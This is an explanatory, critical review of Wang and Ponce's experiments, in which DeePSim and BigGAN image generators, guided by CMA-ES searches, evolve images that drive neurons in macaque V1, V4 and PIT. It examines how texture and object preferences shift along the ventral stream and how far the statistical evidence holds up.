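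A DeePSim code grows longer during a run, as it would even if it wandered at random. Lengthening the code mainly increases the picture's contrast, and higher contrast usually excites visual neurons more, so some of the rise in firing could come from contrast alone. But contrast can't explain why separate runs from one site in 2019 arrived at similar shapes and colours. Wang and Ponce also found that the codes in 264 monkey experiments had moved furthest along directions that visibly change the image. The correlation was 0.32, compared with about 0.2 in simulated runs with random scores, so by this measure the neurons' influence on the codes' path is detectable but modest.

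The preference for CMA-ES over the genetic algorithm comes from the same study. Wang and Ponce first compared 12 algorithms on artificial networks, allowing each 3,000 images. CMA-ES did best, reaching on average 70 per cent of the highest activation that any of them had found for a given unit, compared with 14 per cent for codes picked at random. They then tested a variant of CMA-ES against the genetic algorithm in 14 experiments on two monkeys. In two of these, neither algorithm raised the firing rate significantly. In the other 12, the CMA-ES variant ended with responses 44 per cent higher on average. So even with the same generator, how strongly a neuron responds to its "preferred image" can depend partly on the search algorithm.

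### Different step sizes for the two generators

CMA-ES needs a starting value for σ, and no single value suits both generators. If σ is too small, the images in a round look alike and noise determines their ranking. If it is too large, each round produces unrelated pictures and the centre doesn't move in a consistent direction. Wang and Ponce tested values on units of artificial networks, then kept them fixed for the animal experiments. Their methods section gives 3.0 for DeePSim and 0.06 to 0.12 for BigGAN, but their results section mentions BigGAN values of up to 0.4.

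The two generators use codes on different scales, so the larger number doesn't mean that the DeePSim search was bolder. The numbers in a BigGAN code are normally close to zero, and a random change of about 3 to each of them would take the code far outside the range on which the generator was trained. DeePSim tolerates much larger values. Its codes are also longer, which widens the gap because a random step in n dimensions has a typical length of σ√n. That length is 192 for DeePSim and between 1 and 2 for BigGAN, but a unit of distance in one space has no fixed relation to a unit in the other.

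Wang and Ponce kept all the other CMA-ES settings the same for both generators, but with DeePSim they sometimes used a variant that searched only the 500 or so directions that noticeably change its images. They argue that this matching ensures any difference between the generators comes from the neurons and not from the search, which is a little too strong because it assumes that tuning on artificial units found an equally good step size for both. However, a poor step size for BigGAN would probably have held back the object search in every brain area, and objects did much better in PIT than in V1.

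### A brown surface and a bird

Wang and Ponce illustrate the procedure with a multi-unit PIT site in monkey A. DeePSim's first images were shapeless textures, while BigGAN, which generates objects from the outset, started with something like an alpaca.

Over about 22 rounds, the neuron's firing rate rose with both generators. The DeePSim images turned into a brown curved surface, with no recognisable object. The BigGAN images turned into a bird-like creature standing on grass.

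The two sets of images excited the site about equally. A comparison of some 130 responses from the last two rounds found no significant difference between the generators (P = 0.33). Noise could have hidden a small difference, but including a whole bird evidently gave BigGAN no large advantage. Wang and Ponce note that the curved edge of the bird's neck resembles the edge of the brown surface. They suggest that the site was responding to this edge, which DeePSim could produce on its own but BigGAN could produce only as part of an animal.

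The suggestion fits the images, but the researchers selected this example, and a person who looks for a resemblance between two pictures will often find one because pictures have many features. Measurements across the whole sample are needed to show whether images from one site generally share more than images from different sites.

### The animals, the sites and the data

The main comparison used two male rhesus macaques, monkeys A and B. Wang and Ponce ran 170 paired evolutions and kept 154 (90 from monkey A and 64 from monkey B) after dropping sessions that were unstable or lasted fewer than 15 rounds. Two more males, monkeys C and D, took part only in later tests of how firing changes around the preferred image. Data from two monkeys can show that an effect appears in both, but reveal little about how much monkeys vary.

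Of the 154 sessions, 106 were in PIT, 38 in V4 and only 10 in V1. Any percentage for V1 is therefore rough, even where all 10 sessions agree.

Many of the sessions also share recording sites. Only 51 of the 154 came from electrode locations used once, and the other 103 came from locations used more than once. (Wang and Ponce's breakdown covers all 154 sessions but adds up to 85 locations, not the 87 they report.) An electrode may pick up the same cells on two days or partly different ones, and Wang and Ponce say they can't strictly treat such recordings as either identical or independent. In their main tests, they still count each session separately. If repeated sessions at one location tend to give similar results, the sample contains less independent evidence than 154 independent sessions would, and the reported P values are somewhat too small.

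The processed data behind the figures are free to download from the Open Science Framework, so anyone can recalculate the averages and repeat the tests with sessions grouped by site. Sorting the spikes again or reconsidering which sessions to exclude would require the complete raw recordings, which are available only on request from Ponce.

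## What the two images chosen by one neuron have in common

One PIT site responded about equally to the brown surface and the bird. Wang and Ponce describe another multi-unit PIT site, in monkey B, that responded equally strongly to the two images its searches produced. The BigGAN search ended with a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre. The DeePSim search ended with a jumble of colours that doesn't look like any object but has a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

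### Two explanations for a mismatched pair

The site may respond to a small feature that appears in both images, here the orange-red patch, while the rest of each picture makes little difference. Or it may respond to two unrelated things, and each generator happened to produce a different one. Wang and Ponce call this second possibility superposition, a term from research on artificial neural networks.

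In that research, "superposition" has a narrower meaning. A network with 100 neurons could represent 100 features by giving each feature its own neuron. It can represent more than 100 if each feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons, but then each neuron takes part in several patterns and responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small artificial networks in which such "polysemantic" neurons form. A neuron can also respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, warns against treating polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition. In the monkeys, an obvious alternative cause is that most recording sites blend the spikes of several cells.

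These two explanations don't cover every possibility. A site might respond to several small, unrelated features, and some visual neurons have a feature that suppresses their firing as well as one that raises it. Still, if a shared feature drives the site, its two images should resemble each other more than images from two different sites do. If the generators found unrelated things, there is no reason to expect this. Wang and Ponce therefore compared same-site pairs with different-site pairs in several ways.

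### Mapping where in the image the response comes from

They first tried to locate the part of each image that mattered, using what they call an attribution mask. They ran the images from a search through AlexNet, the recognition network behind DeePSim, and took the output of its last convolutional layer. This layer divides an image into a grid of 13 × 13 locations and describes each location with 256 numbers, one for each visual feature that the layer detects. For each location separately, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the site's firing rate from these numbers:

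r<sub>k</sub> ≈ b + w<sub>1</sub>F<sub>1k</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>F<sub>2k</sub> + … + w<sub>256</sub>F<sub>256k</sub>

Here r<sub>k</sub> is the response to image k, F<sub>1k</sub> to F<sub>256k</sub> are the features of that image at the chosen location, and the regression fits b and the weights w. The mask has high values at locations whose features predict the firing rate well.

The value is the adjusted R<sup>2</sup>, which measures the share of the variation in firing that the regression accounts for, with a correction for the number of features:

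R<sup>2</sup><sub>adj</sub> = 1 − (1 − R<sup>2</sup>)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

where n is the number of images and p the number of features. The correction matters a great deal here. With 900 images and 256 features, a regression on pure noise would appear to account for about 28 per cent of the variation, and the adjustment brings this down to around zero.

Across the experiments, a mask's average fit ranged from −0.08 to 0.74, with an overall mean of 0.20. The fit tended to be better when firing had risen more during the search (correlation 0.67). Masks with better fits were also smoother, with fewer abrupt changes from one location to the next. This would be expected if masks with good fits pick out a real region and those with poor fits mostly reflect noise.

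The masks are less precise than the grid makes them look. Each location in AlexNet's last convolutional layer draws on a square of the image 163 pixels wide, about 70 per cent of the image's width, although the middle of the square has the most influence. Neighbouring locations therefore draw on much of the same area. The regressions also can't distinguish a feature that raises firing from one that only became more common as the search went on.

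Wang and Ponce then correlated the DeePSim mask with the BigGAN mask for 84 same-site pairs. The median correlation was 0.13, against 0.004 for masks from different sites (P = 6.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup>). The comparison with different sites accounts for biases in the generators, such as BigGAN's tendency to put an object in the middle of every picture, which would make masks from any two sites somewhat alike. The two masks from one site therefore agree more than chance would produce, but the agreement is usually weak and varied widely between sites, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.60.

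Another difficulty is that a mask records where the informative part of an image lies, not what is there. If a site's receptive field covers the upper left of the picture, both masks should favour the upper left, even if the site responds to an orange patch in one image and a striped edge in the other. Placing the images to suit each receptive field reduces this problem but is unlikely to remove it. The ten unchanging reference images may also have made the masks more alike. According to the methods section, they went into the regressions along with the generated images, so the same reference images and responses may have helped to produce both masks for a site.

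A second analysis examined more directly what the site responded to. Wang and Ponce took the largest connected region of good fit in each mask and averaged the regression weights within it to list the features associated with higher or lower firing. The median correlation between these lists was 0.034 for the same recording channel and 0.003 for different channels, a difference Wang and Ponce describe as a small to moderate effect. A randomly chosen same-channel correlation would be larger than a randomly chosen different-channel one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The evidence that the two images share a feature is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they share a location.

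Wang and Ponce also looked for local resemblance without using the firing rates. They used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that approximates human judgements, to map how closely two images match at each point. They then scored each map by how far the similarity was concentrated in small areas. Same-site pairs averaged 0.0017 and different-site pairs 0.0016, a tiny difference but consistent enough to be highly significant (P = 3.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>). The score doesn't separate pairs well even without biological noise. When units in AlexNet drove the searches, the averages were 0.0017 and 0.0015.

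### Measuring how alike the images are

For overall similarity, Wang and Ponce used a version of ResNet-50, another recognition network, whose training makes it harder to fool with tiny changes to an image. A late layer of the network turns each picture into a list of numbers. The similarity of two pictures with lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

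Two lists score 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers compared the most activating DeePSim and BigGAN images from each of the 154 sessions. The mean similarity was 0.414 for images from the same session and 0.397 for images from different sessions.

The gap of 0.017 is small compared with how much the scores vary. Their standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, was 0.084 for the same-session pairs and 0.078 for the others, so the gap is about 0.2 standard deviations and the two sets of scores overlap almost completely. If both sets follow bell-shaped curves, a random same-site pair will be more alike than a random different-site pair about 56 times in 100.

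The gap is still statistically detectable (P = 0.009) because averaging over 154 sessions removes much of the variation. In the worst case, where repeat sessions at an electrode location added no new information, the P value would rise to about 0.05.

Wang and Ponce tried to sharpen the comparison by removing parts of the images that might not affect the site's firing. For each search, they fitted an encoding model, which predicts the site's firing rate for any image, to the pictures shown and the responses they evoked. The model starts with the units of an artificial network whose activity rose and fell with the site's firing, then adjusts the weight given to each feature and position. The researchers could calculate the model's gradient, so they used it to search directly for the image that the model predicts will excite the site most. They call this image a feature exemplar. It should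 emphasise the features and positions that matter most in the model, but a different image may excite the site more.

The exemplars scored 0.539 for the same site and 0.521 for different sites. Wang and Ponce note that similarity increased, which is true, but it increased by nearly the same amount for both kinds of pair (0.125 and 0.124). Making exemplars brought all the images closer together, and the gap between same-site and different-site pairs barely moved, from 0.017 to 0.018. The same comparison with other networks and layers gave a similar picture:

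| Images compared | Network and layer | Same site | Different sites | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | ResNet-50 (robust), layer 4 | 0.414 | 0.397 | 0.22 |
| Exemplars | ResNet-50 (robust), layer 4 | 0.539 | 0.521 | 0.25 |
| Exemplars | ResNet-50 (robust), layer 3 | 0.815 | 0.805 | 0.21 |
| Exemplars | VGG, conv4 | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.22 |
| Exemplars | VGG, conv5 | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.20 |
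| Exemplars | AlexNet, conv4 | 0.609 | 0.578 | 0.32 |
| Exemplars | AlexNet, conv5 | 0.481 | 0.439 | 0.33 |

The last column divides each gap by the standard deviation of the different-site pairs. Same-site exemplars were more alike in every row, so the result doesn't depend on one network's measure of similarity. But every row uses the same 154 pairs of exemplars, so the rows are not independent confirmations.

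Both searches raised the firing rate significantly in only 87 of the 154 sessions. Each of the other 67 pairs contains at least one image that the site did little to shape, which would hide some of any real resemblance and shrink the gap. The different-site pairs could widen it. They include every possible mismatch between sessions, and nearly half of them combine sites from two brain areas. Images that V1 sites select may differ in general ways from images that PIT sites select, so part of the gap could come from the brain area, or even the monkey, rather than the individual site. Comparing each site only with others in the same area of the same animal would remove this uncertainty.

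### How far the results favour a shared local feature

Wang and Ponce conclude that their results favour local features over superposition, in line with the "critical feature" hypothesis. This is the more natural reading for a pair like the two images with the orange-red patch, but the measurements don't show that it holds for most sites.

The small gap in overall similarity is compatible with their view. If two images share one patch and differ everywhere else, a similarity score for the whole image should rise only slightly. Artificial units, whose responses contain no noise, behaved in a broadly similar way. When Wang and Ponce repeated searches for the same unit, images from a single generator were the most alike. Images from the two different generators were less alike, but still more alike than images from different units. So the choice of generator changes the image considerably even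 when the unit is the same.

But superposition could also produce a small gap. If a site responds to two unrelated things, both generators will sometimes find the same one, and those sessions would raise the average similarity of same-site pairs. The average could also be the same whether every pair shares a little or a few pairs share a lot and the rest share nothing. The mask correlations vary widely, so the second case is possible.

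Wang and Ponce concede that superposition may still occur in certain time windows. Each image's score is an average over 150 milliseconds, so it would not show whether a site responded to one thing early in that period and to something unrelated later. They have some reason to suspect this, since the time courses of a site's responses to two images tended to differ more when the images were less alike.

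A more direct test would be to show the suspected feature alone and then cover it up. If the orange-red patch drives the site in monkey B, the patch alone should keep most of the response, and painting over it should sharply reduce the response to both images. If the site responds to two unrelated things, painting over the patch should leave the response to at least one image largely intact. The attribution masks would be a good guide to where to paint, and the experiment would not depend on any network's measure of similarity.

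### The same question about artificial neurons

Researchers who study artificial networks are also reconsidering how often one neuron mixes unrelated concepts. The best-known example of such mixing was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the AI company Goodfire, disputes the early evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and attributes that evidence to flaws in the design of the old image model and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary design improvements, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the model's last layer became easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, found that most neurons in a language model have one role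 or one that clearly dominates, though some do mix unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, makes a narrower claim. A neuron in a language model often fires on unrelated inputs, but it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. Both language-model studies reached these results by tracing how a neuron's activity affects the rest of the network. Wang and Ponce could record what made a site fire, but not how cells further along the pathway used its signal.

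## How V1, V4 and PIT differed

Both searches tried to raise the firing rate of the same site, but their success depended on the brain area. In V1, every DeePSim search succeeded and no BigGAN search did. In V4, DeePSim succeeded almost every time and BigGAN about half the time, while in PIT the two succeeded about equally often. Wang and Ponce interpret this pattern as a change in alignment along the ventral stream.

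### Alignment as an easy climb

Each search looks for the highest point of a function that combines the generator G with the neuron's average response f:

h(z) = f(G(z))

This function is like a landscape in which each code is a location and the firing rate is its height. A neuron and a generator are well aligned if the landscape is smooth, because the responses to one round of images then show which way is uphill.

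Alignment depends on how a generator arranges its images as well as on which images it can make. For example, a neuron might fire most to a line tilted at 30 degrees and less as the line turns away from that angle. If a generator turns the code z into a line tilted by z degrees, the firing rate rises steadily as z approaches 30. A second generator could draw the same lines in shuffled order, so that the codes 29, 30 and 31 give tilts of 112, 5 and 74 degrees. It can still draw the line that excites the neuron most, but a search would find it only by luck.

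Two complicated functions can also combine into a simple one. BigGAN turns a few numbers that control an animal's pose or size into nearly 200,000 pixel values. A neuron whose firing followed the animal's size, however the other pixels changed, would in effect undo the generator's calculation, and its firing would rise smoothly with the code. In a talk at Yale, *The Dynamic Alignment of Ventral Stream Neuronal Tuning with Generative Object Manifold*, Wang proposed that inferotemporal neurons act as approximate "inverse functions" for BigGAN. Wang also hypothesized more generally in the talk that a search fails when the combination of neuron and generator is too complex.

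Wang and Ponce tested the general hypothesis in a simulation. They gave a made-up neuron the simplest possible tuning, a single bell-shaped hill that is equally steep in every direction:

f(x) = exp(−‖x − x<sub>0</sub>‖<sup>2</sup> / 2s<sup>2</sup>)

Here x<sub>0</sub> is the best stimulus, s is the width of the hill, and the highest possible response is 1. The researchers replaced the image generator with RealNVP, a network made of reversible steps. It gives every x exactly one code, so there was always a code that produced the best stimulus. They tried eight network depths and eight code lengths, with ten random seeds for each combination. As the network became deeper, the average best response fell further below 1, both with CMA-ES and with Adam, which follows the gradient.

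False peaks can't explain the result, because a reversible distortion of a landscape with one hill still has one hill. The chain rule gives the slope that the search has to follow as

∇h(z) = J<sup>T</sup>∇f

where J is a table of how much each part of x changes with each number in the code. A deeper network makes J vary more from place to place, so the uphill direction keeps changing and some slopes become almost flat. Image generators are not reversible. They can add false peaks, or have no code at all for the best image, so a search through one of them can fail for more reasons than the simulation includes.

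Nobody can map the whole landscape for a real neuron, so Wang and Ponce inferred its smoothness from three measures of the searches: how often they succeeded, how strongly the site fired at the start and end, and how many rounds the climb took. *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang's doctoral dissertation (2023), includes an earlier analysis of the same sessions. It explains the idea by comparing the neuron to a patron and the generator to an artist. An artist who shares the patron's taste starts with a better sketch and needs fewer corrections.

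### How often the searches succeeded

Wang and Ponce compared firing in the first two rounds of each search with firing in the two consecutive rounds where it was highest. They counted the search as a success if a t-test gave P < 0.01. Wang's dissertation also reports results for a looser threshold, P < 0.05, and for a test that uses the last two rounds instead of the best two.

| Area and generator | Best two rounds, P < 0.01 | Best two rounds, P < 0.05 | Last two rounds, P < 0.01 |
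|---|---|---|---|
| V1, DeePSim | 10/10 (100%) | 10/10 (100%) | 10/10 (100%) |
| V1, BigGAN | 0/10 (0%) | 2/10 (20%) | 0/10 (0%) |
| V4, DeePSim | 37/38 (97%) | 37/38 (97%) | 35/38 (92%) |
| V4, BigGAN | 20/38 (53%) | 24/38 (63%) | 15/38 (39%) |
| PIT, DeePSim | 67/106 (63%) | 69/106 (65%) | 59/106 (56%) |
| PIT, BigGAN | 65/106 (61%) | 78/106 (74%) | 54/106 (51%) |

The looser threshold mostly helps BigGAN. Its overall success rate rises from 55 to 68 per cent, while DeePSim's rises only from 74 to 75 per cent, and BigGAN moves ahead of DeePSim in PIT. But the looser test is easy to pass by chance, because it uses the best rounds out of many. By a rough calculation, a site whose average response never changed over 30 rounds would pass it about one time in five, compared with about one time in 20 for the strict test. BigGAN's two successes in V1 are therefore about what chance would produce.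 The test on the last two rounds avoids this selection and gives the same overall pattern as the strict test.

The success rates are weaker evidence for a steady trend than they look. BigGAN's rise from 53 per cent in V4 to 61 per cent in PIT could easily be chance with samples of this size. DeePSim's fall from 97 to 63 per cent is too large for that, but it may not mean that textures suit PIT neurons less. In 26 of the 106 PIT sessions, neither search worked. Searches with one generator were also much more likely to succeed when those with the other did (P = 1.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup>), which Wang and Ponce attribute to common factors such as the site's responsiveness and signal quality.

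A comparison within sessions reduces this problem. According to counts in Wang's dissertation, when the DeePSim search passed the strict test, showing that the site could steer a search, the BigGAN search also passed in none of 10 sessions in V1, 20 of 37 in V4 (54 per cent) and 52 of 67 in PIT (78 per cent). Only the BigGAN search passed in 13 other sessions in PIT, but this never happened in V1 or V4. These figures support Wang and Ponce's conclusion better than the separate success rates do.

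DeePSim succeeded in all ten V1 sessions and BigGAN in none, which is the widest gap of the three areas but comes from the smallest sample. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for their true success rates are 69 to 100 per cent for DeePSim and 0 to 31 per cent for BigGAN. These don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but ten sessions are too few to show how much V1 neurons differ from one another. Some of the recorded neurons may also be in V2, the next visual area, because the electrodes were at the border between the two. Wang's dissertation labels these sites "V1/V2".

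### Firing before and after the search

The success test measures how much a site's firing rose, regardless of how high it started. To compare firing levels, Wang and Ponce divided each round's average response by the highest round average the site reached with either generator, so the session's best round has a value of 1.

In the first round, BigGAN's images produced significantly more firing than DeePSim's in V1 (P = 0.007), V4 (P = 9 × 10<sup>−5</sup>) and PIT (P = 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>). Wang suggests this was because BigGAN's first images already contained colours and objects, while DeePSim's were colourless textures. The researchers chose to start the DeePSim searches with codes fitted to a set of artificial textures, and the BigGAN searches with random codes close to zero. Starting DeePSim with more colourful textures might have reduced BigGAN's lead.

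BigGAN's lead soon disappeared in V1 and V4. Over the first four rounds combined, the generators did not differ significantly in either area (P = 0.84 and 0.73), but BigGAN was still ahead in PIT (P < 0.002). Wang and Ponce made errors in reporting this comparison. They list 11 pairs of values for V1, which had only ten sessions, and effect sizes of up to 1.49 on a scale that ends at 1. The average responses over the full searches show the same pattern, with DeePSim overtaking BigGAN early in V1 and V4 but not in PIT.

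In sessions where at least one search succeeded, DeePSim's images produced more firing than BigGAN's by the last round in V1 (P = 0.001) and V4 (P = 7 × 10<sup>−7</sup>). BigGAN's higher initial firing left less room for an increase, but that can't explain its failures in V1, because the same sites went on to fire more for DeePSim's images. In PIT, the difference was not significant overall (P = 0.16), although BigGAN's images produced slightly more firing in monkey A (P = 0.025). Monkey B showed no significant difference (P = 0.49).

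Because these averages include sessions in which one of the searches failed, Wang and Ponce repeated the comparison using only sessions in which both succeeded by the looser test. In the 24 V4 sessions, the final level was 0.898 for DeePSim and 0.784 for BigGAN. In the 61 PIT sessions, it was 0.821 for DeePSim and 0.820 for BigGAN. Only two V1 sessions qualified, too few for a useful comparison.

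The PIT averages are almost identical, but individual sites could still respond more to one generator's images. Wang and Ponce counted the sessions in which one generator's images produced significantly more firing in a given round. In V1 and V4, BigGAN led in about 40 per cent of sessions at first, but in almost none after two or three rounds. By then, DeePSim led in about 60 per cent. In PIT, BigGAN led in more than 40 per cent of sessions throughout. Some PIT sites evidently had a clear preference for BigGAN's images, and the similar final averages suggest that other sites' preferences for textures balanced this.

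John writes in the Kempner Institute's summary that V1 neurons "lit up" for DeePSim's textures. This fits the end of the search better than the start, when V1 sites fired more for BigGAN's images. Texture alone did not excite them strongly, and the search had to find the right textures. John also writes that V4 neurons favoured textures "less decisively", which fits BigGAN's success in about half the V4 sessions. The claim that BigGAN's space "matched better with higher-level regions like PIT" is true if it means better than with V1, but BigGAN did not match PIT clearly better than DeePSim did.

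### How many rounds the climb took

Wang and Ponce measured speed by the number of rounds a successful search needed to reach most of its total increase in firing. With DeePSim, this took an average of 10.1 rounds in V1, 14.3 in V4 and 22.1 in PIT. BigGAN searches showed no slowing from V4 to PIT, and none succeeded in V1. In the 52 PIT sessions where both searches passed the strict test, BigGAN needed 17.7 rounds and DeePSim 22.3 (P = 0.0015).

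It is unclear what "most" means here, because the 2026 article sets the threshold at 80 per cent of the increase, while Wang's dissertation gives the same averages with a threshold of 63.2 per cent. A rising curve normally takes longer to reach 80 per cent than 63.2 per cent, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. The comparison between generators is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because Wang and Ponce found the same pattern with other thresholds.

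DeePSim may also have progressed more slowly in PIT because images that strongly activate PIT neurons are harder to find with any generator. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (2022), Wang and Ponce mapped firing around the images that DeePSim searches produced and found smooth, bell-shaped peaks. Wang's dissertation adds that these peaks became narrower from V1 to PIT and seemed to depend on more features at once. A search confined to 50 random dimensions could still reach a peak in the earlier areas, but this became harder further along the pathway. The narrower peaks are probably not the whole explanation, because BigGAN searches did not slow from V4 to PIT, although that evidence is limited because only 20 BigGAN searches succeeded in V4.

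Comparing the generators within PIT is also less reliable than comparing areas, because the two searches used different code lengths and step sizes, both of which can affect the number of rounds. These settings were similar in every area, so they can't easily explain why DeePSim took twice as long in PIT as in V1.

### Object-like images from V4 and PIT

Wang also used the images to compare the areas. He scored each image with a version of the object detector YOLO, using its highest confidence for any object it detected, or zero if it detected none. Random DeePSim images averaged 0.220, random BigGAN images 0.618 and ImageNet photographs 0.643. Wang then compared the first five and last five rounds of successful searches.

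| Area and generator | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| V4, DeePSim | 0.304 | 0.315 |
| PIT, DeePSim | 0.279 | 0.331 |
| V4, BigGAN | 0.653 | 0.581 |
| PIT, BigGAN | 0.684 | 0.667 |

With both generators, PIT sites ended with more object-like images than V4 sites. The largest change was in BigGAN images guided by V4 sites, which became less object-like than random BigGAN images. When a BigGAN search failed, the objectness score rose slightly in both areas, so the fall in V4 was not just due to running the search for longer. Wang's statistical tests treat thousands of images as independent although they come from a few dozen sessions. This makes small changes look more certain than they are, so BigGAN's fall of 0.072 in V4 is more convincing than DeePSim's rise of 0.011 there.

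Wang also used a late layer of ResNet-50 to compare the two generators' final images from each session, separately for V4 and PIT. In PIT, images from the same site had an average similarity of 0.438, compared with 0.407 for shuffled pairs (P = 0.0006). In V4, images from the same site were no more alike than shuffled pairs, with averages of 0.435 and 0.438. The late layer mainly captures complex features, so it might miss simpler ones that the V4 images share. By this measure, though, the resemblance between the two generators' images, which was weak across the whole sample, seems to come mainly from PIT.

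### Whether BigGAN is simply harder to steer

BigGAN has a more complicated architecture than DeePSim, so it may be harder to steer using any neuron's responses. The results may therefore reflect a defect of the generator more than a property of the visual cortex.

There is good evidence that BigGAN is at a disadvantage. The RealNVP simulation showed that a deeper network alone can make a simple peak harder to reach. When Wang and Ponce ran the same pair of searches on artificial vision networks, DeePSim also did better at every layer they tested. The search algorithm accounts for part of the gap. In their 2021 study of latent spaces, Wang and Ponce found that a version of CMA-ES that follows the directions in which images change most reached higher activations in BigGAN than the standard version. With DeePSim, its main benefit was that it needed fewer images. But Wang reports that even the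 better algorithms rarely brought BigGAN up to DeePSim's level in artificial networks.

Wang and Ponce reply that a generator that was merely hard to steer would do worse in every area. BigGAN instead did much worse in V1, moderately worse in V4 and about as well as DeePSim in PIT. The logic is easier to see if DeePSim's lead in an area is written as

lead = (fit of DeePSim − fit of BigGAN) + k

where "fit" is how well each generator suits neurons in that area and k is the general advantage of being easier to steer. If k is the same everywhere, it cancels when one area's lead is subtracted from another's. In the sessions where both searches succeeded, DeePSim's lead was 0.114 in V4 and 0.001 in PIT. The difference of 0.113 therefore can't come from k.

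This answers the objection well for the trend, but it leaves the meaning of the tie in PIT uncertain. If DeePSim has a general advantage, a tie means that PIT neurons preferred BigGAN's images, but only enough to offset the greater difficulty of reaching them. If that advantage, k, were 0.05, the observed lead of 0.001 would correspond to a preference of about 0.05 for BigGAN. Nobody has measured k for real neurons, so the experiment shows that the balance shifts towards objects along the pathway but can't show where the two generators are truly equal.

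The reply also depends on k being constant. Wang and Ponce kept each generator's search settings broadly the same across areas, which supports this. A disadvantage that varied from neuron to neuron would be harder to answer. A V1 site responds to a small patch of the visual field, while many of the numbers in a BigGAN code change the whole object or its pose. A BigGAN search might therefore fail at such a site because the code allows little independent control over one patch, rather than because the picture contains an object.

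This would still count as poor alignment by Wang and Ponce's definition, because the combined function f(G(z)) would be hard to climb. But the finding would then concern local control over the image more than a difference between textures and objects. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the generators differ in architecture as well as in their training and the content of their codes. BigGAN uses self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, and its code adjusts the calculation at several stages, while DeePSim has a simpler series of layers.

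Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not determine which of these differences matters, and they propose changing the network layer or the training objective one at a time. DeePSim generators built on different layers of the same recognition network would be a natural start, because the training method could stay the same while the features changed. Wang's dissertation suggests a gradual series of generators, perhaps diffusion models whose images shift from patterns to objects as the text prompt changes. If the shift from V1 to PIT appeared along such a series, differences in architecture could no longer explain it.

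Other researchers have already used the result to choose a generator. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), a study of the image changes that leave a unit's response the same, uses the fc6 version of DeePSim and cites Wang and Ponce's preprint as the reason. It avoids large GANs and diffusion models on the grounds that they would add photorealistic details that units in early and middle stages are unlikely to encode. That choice is reasonable whichever difference between the generators explains the result. The better generator for areas beyond PIT is unknown, and Wang and Ponce recommend testing whether regions further forward align even more closely with BigGAN.

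## How PIT responses shift from textures to objects within a fifth of a second

By the end of the searches, PIT sites fired about equally, on average, for texture images and object images between 50 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared. But Wang and Ponce found that texture images produced more firing early in this period and object images produced more later.

### What a single average leaves out

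To find out when a site fires, researchers line up its recordings at the moment each image appeared and average the firing rate at each moment afterwards. The result is the response time course, which Wang and Ponce plot as a "peri-stimulus time histogram", or PSTH. The search program used only the mean rate, and two very different responses can have the same mean. For example, a made-up site might respond as follows, in spikes per second:

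| Image | 50–100 ms | 100–200 ms | Mean, 50–200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Object | 20 | 50 | 40 |

The search would rank these images equally. It could also raise the score by strengthening any part of the response, including the firing that some neurons produce when an image disappears. That firing can't explain a change at around 110 milliseconds. PIT sites took about 50 milliseconds to respond to an image, so its removal at 100 milliseconds could hardly affect them before about 150.

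### Following the response in 10-millisecond bins

Wang and Ponce divided the first 200 milliseconds after each image appeared into 20 bins and calculated the site's firing rate in each bin for every round of the search. This gave them 20 curves per search instead of one, each showing how the firing rate in one bin changed over the rounds as the images changed. A site firing at 40 spikes per second produces an average of only 0.4 spikes per 10-millisecond bin, or about 12 over a round of 30 images, so the pattern becomes clear only after averaging across sessions.

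They used the V4 and PIT sessions in which both searches had succeeded by the looser test. V1 had too few.

| Time after the image appeared | V4 | PIT |
|---|---|---|
| 50–90 ms | Textures ahead | Textures ahead |
| 90–110 ms | Textures ahead | Lead changes over |
| After 110 ms | About equal | Objects ahead |

Wang and Ponce conclude that V4 responses showed "no temporal difference", but in their own results the texture lead in V4 disappeared after 110 milliseconds. In both V4 and PIT, the balance shifted towards objects as the response went on. V4 sites favoured textures more strongly overall, so a similar shift might have erased the texture preference in V4 but reversed it in PIT.

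The early and late leads in PIT are also less independent than they look. In the same PIT sessions, the final averages for textures and objects were almost identical. If the averages are equal, the differences across the period must add up to zero:

Σ [r<sub>texture</sub>(t) − r<sub>object</sub>(t)] = 0,  for t from 50 to 200 ms

A texture lead in one part of the period therefore requires an object lead in another, so the new information is when each occurred. The texture lead lasted about 40 milliseconds and the object lead about 90, so by the end of the search the object lead must have been, on average, a little under half as large as the texture lead.

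### Which differences survive correction

A second analysis asked which part of the response grew during a successful search. Wang and Ponce subtracted the time course in the first round from the time course in the best round, then divided by the total increase:

share(t) = [r<sub>best</sub>(t) − r<sub>first</sub>(t)] / Σ<sub>s</sub> [r<sub>best</sub>(s) − r<sub>first</sub>(s)]

In PIT, BigGAN searches gained a smaller share of their increase than DeePSim searches did at 50–60 milliseconds (P = 0.034) and 60–70 milliseconds (P = 0.011), but a larger share at 100–110 milliseconds (P = 0.035) and 120–130 milliseconds (P = 0.0036).

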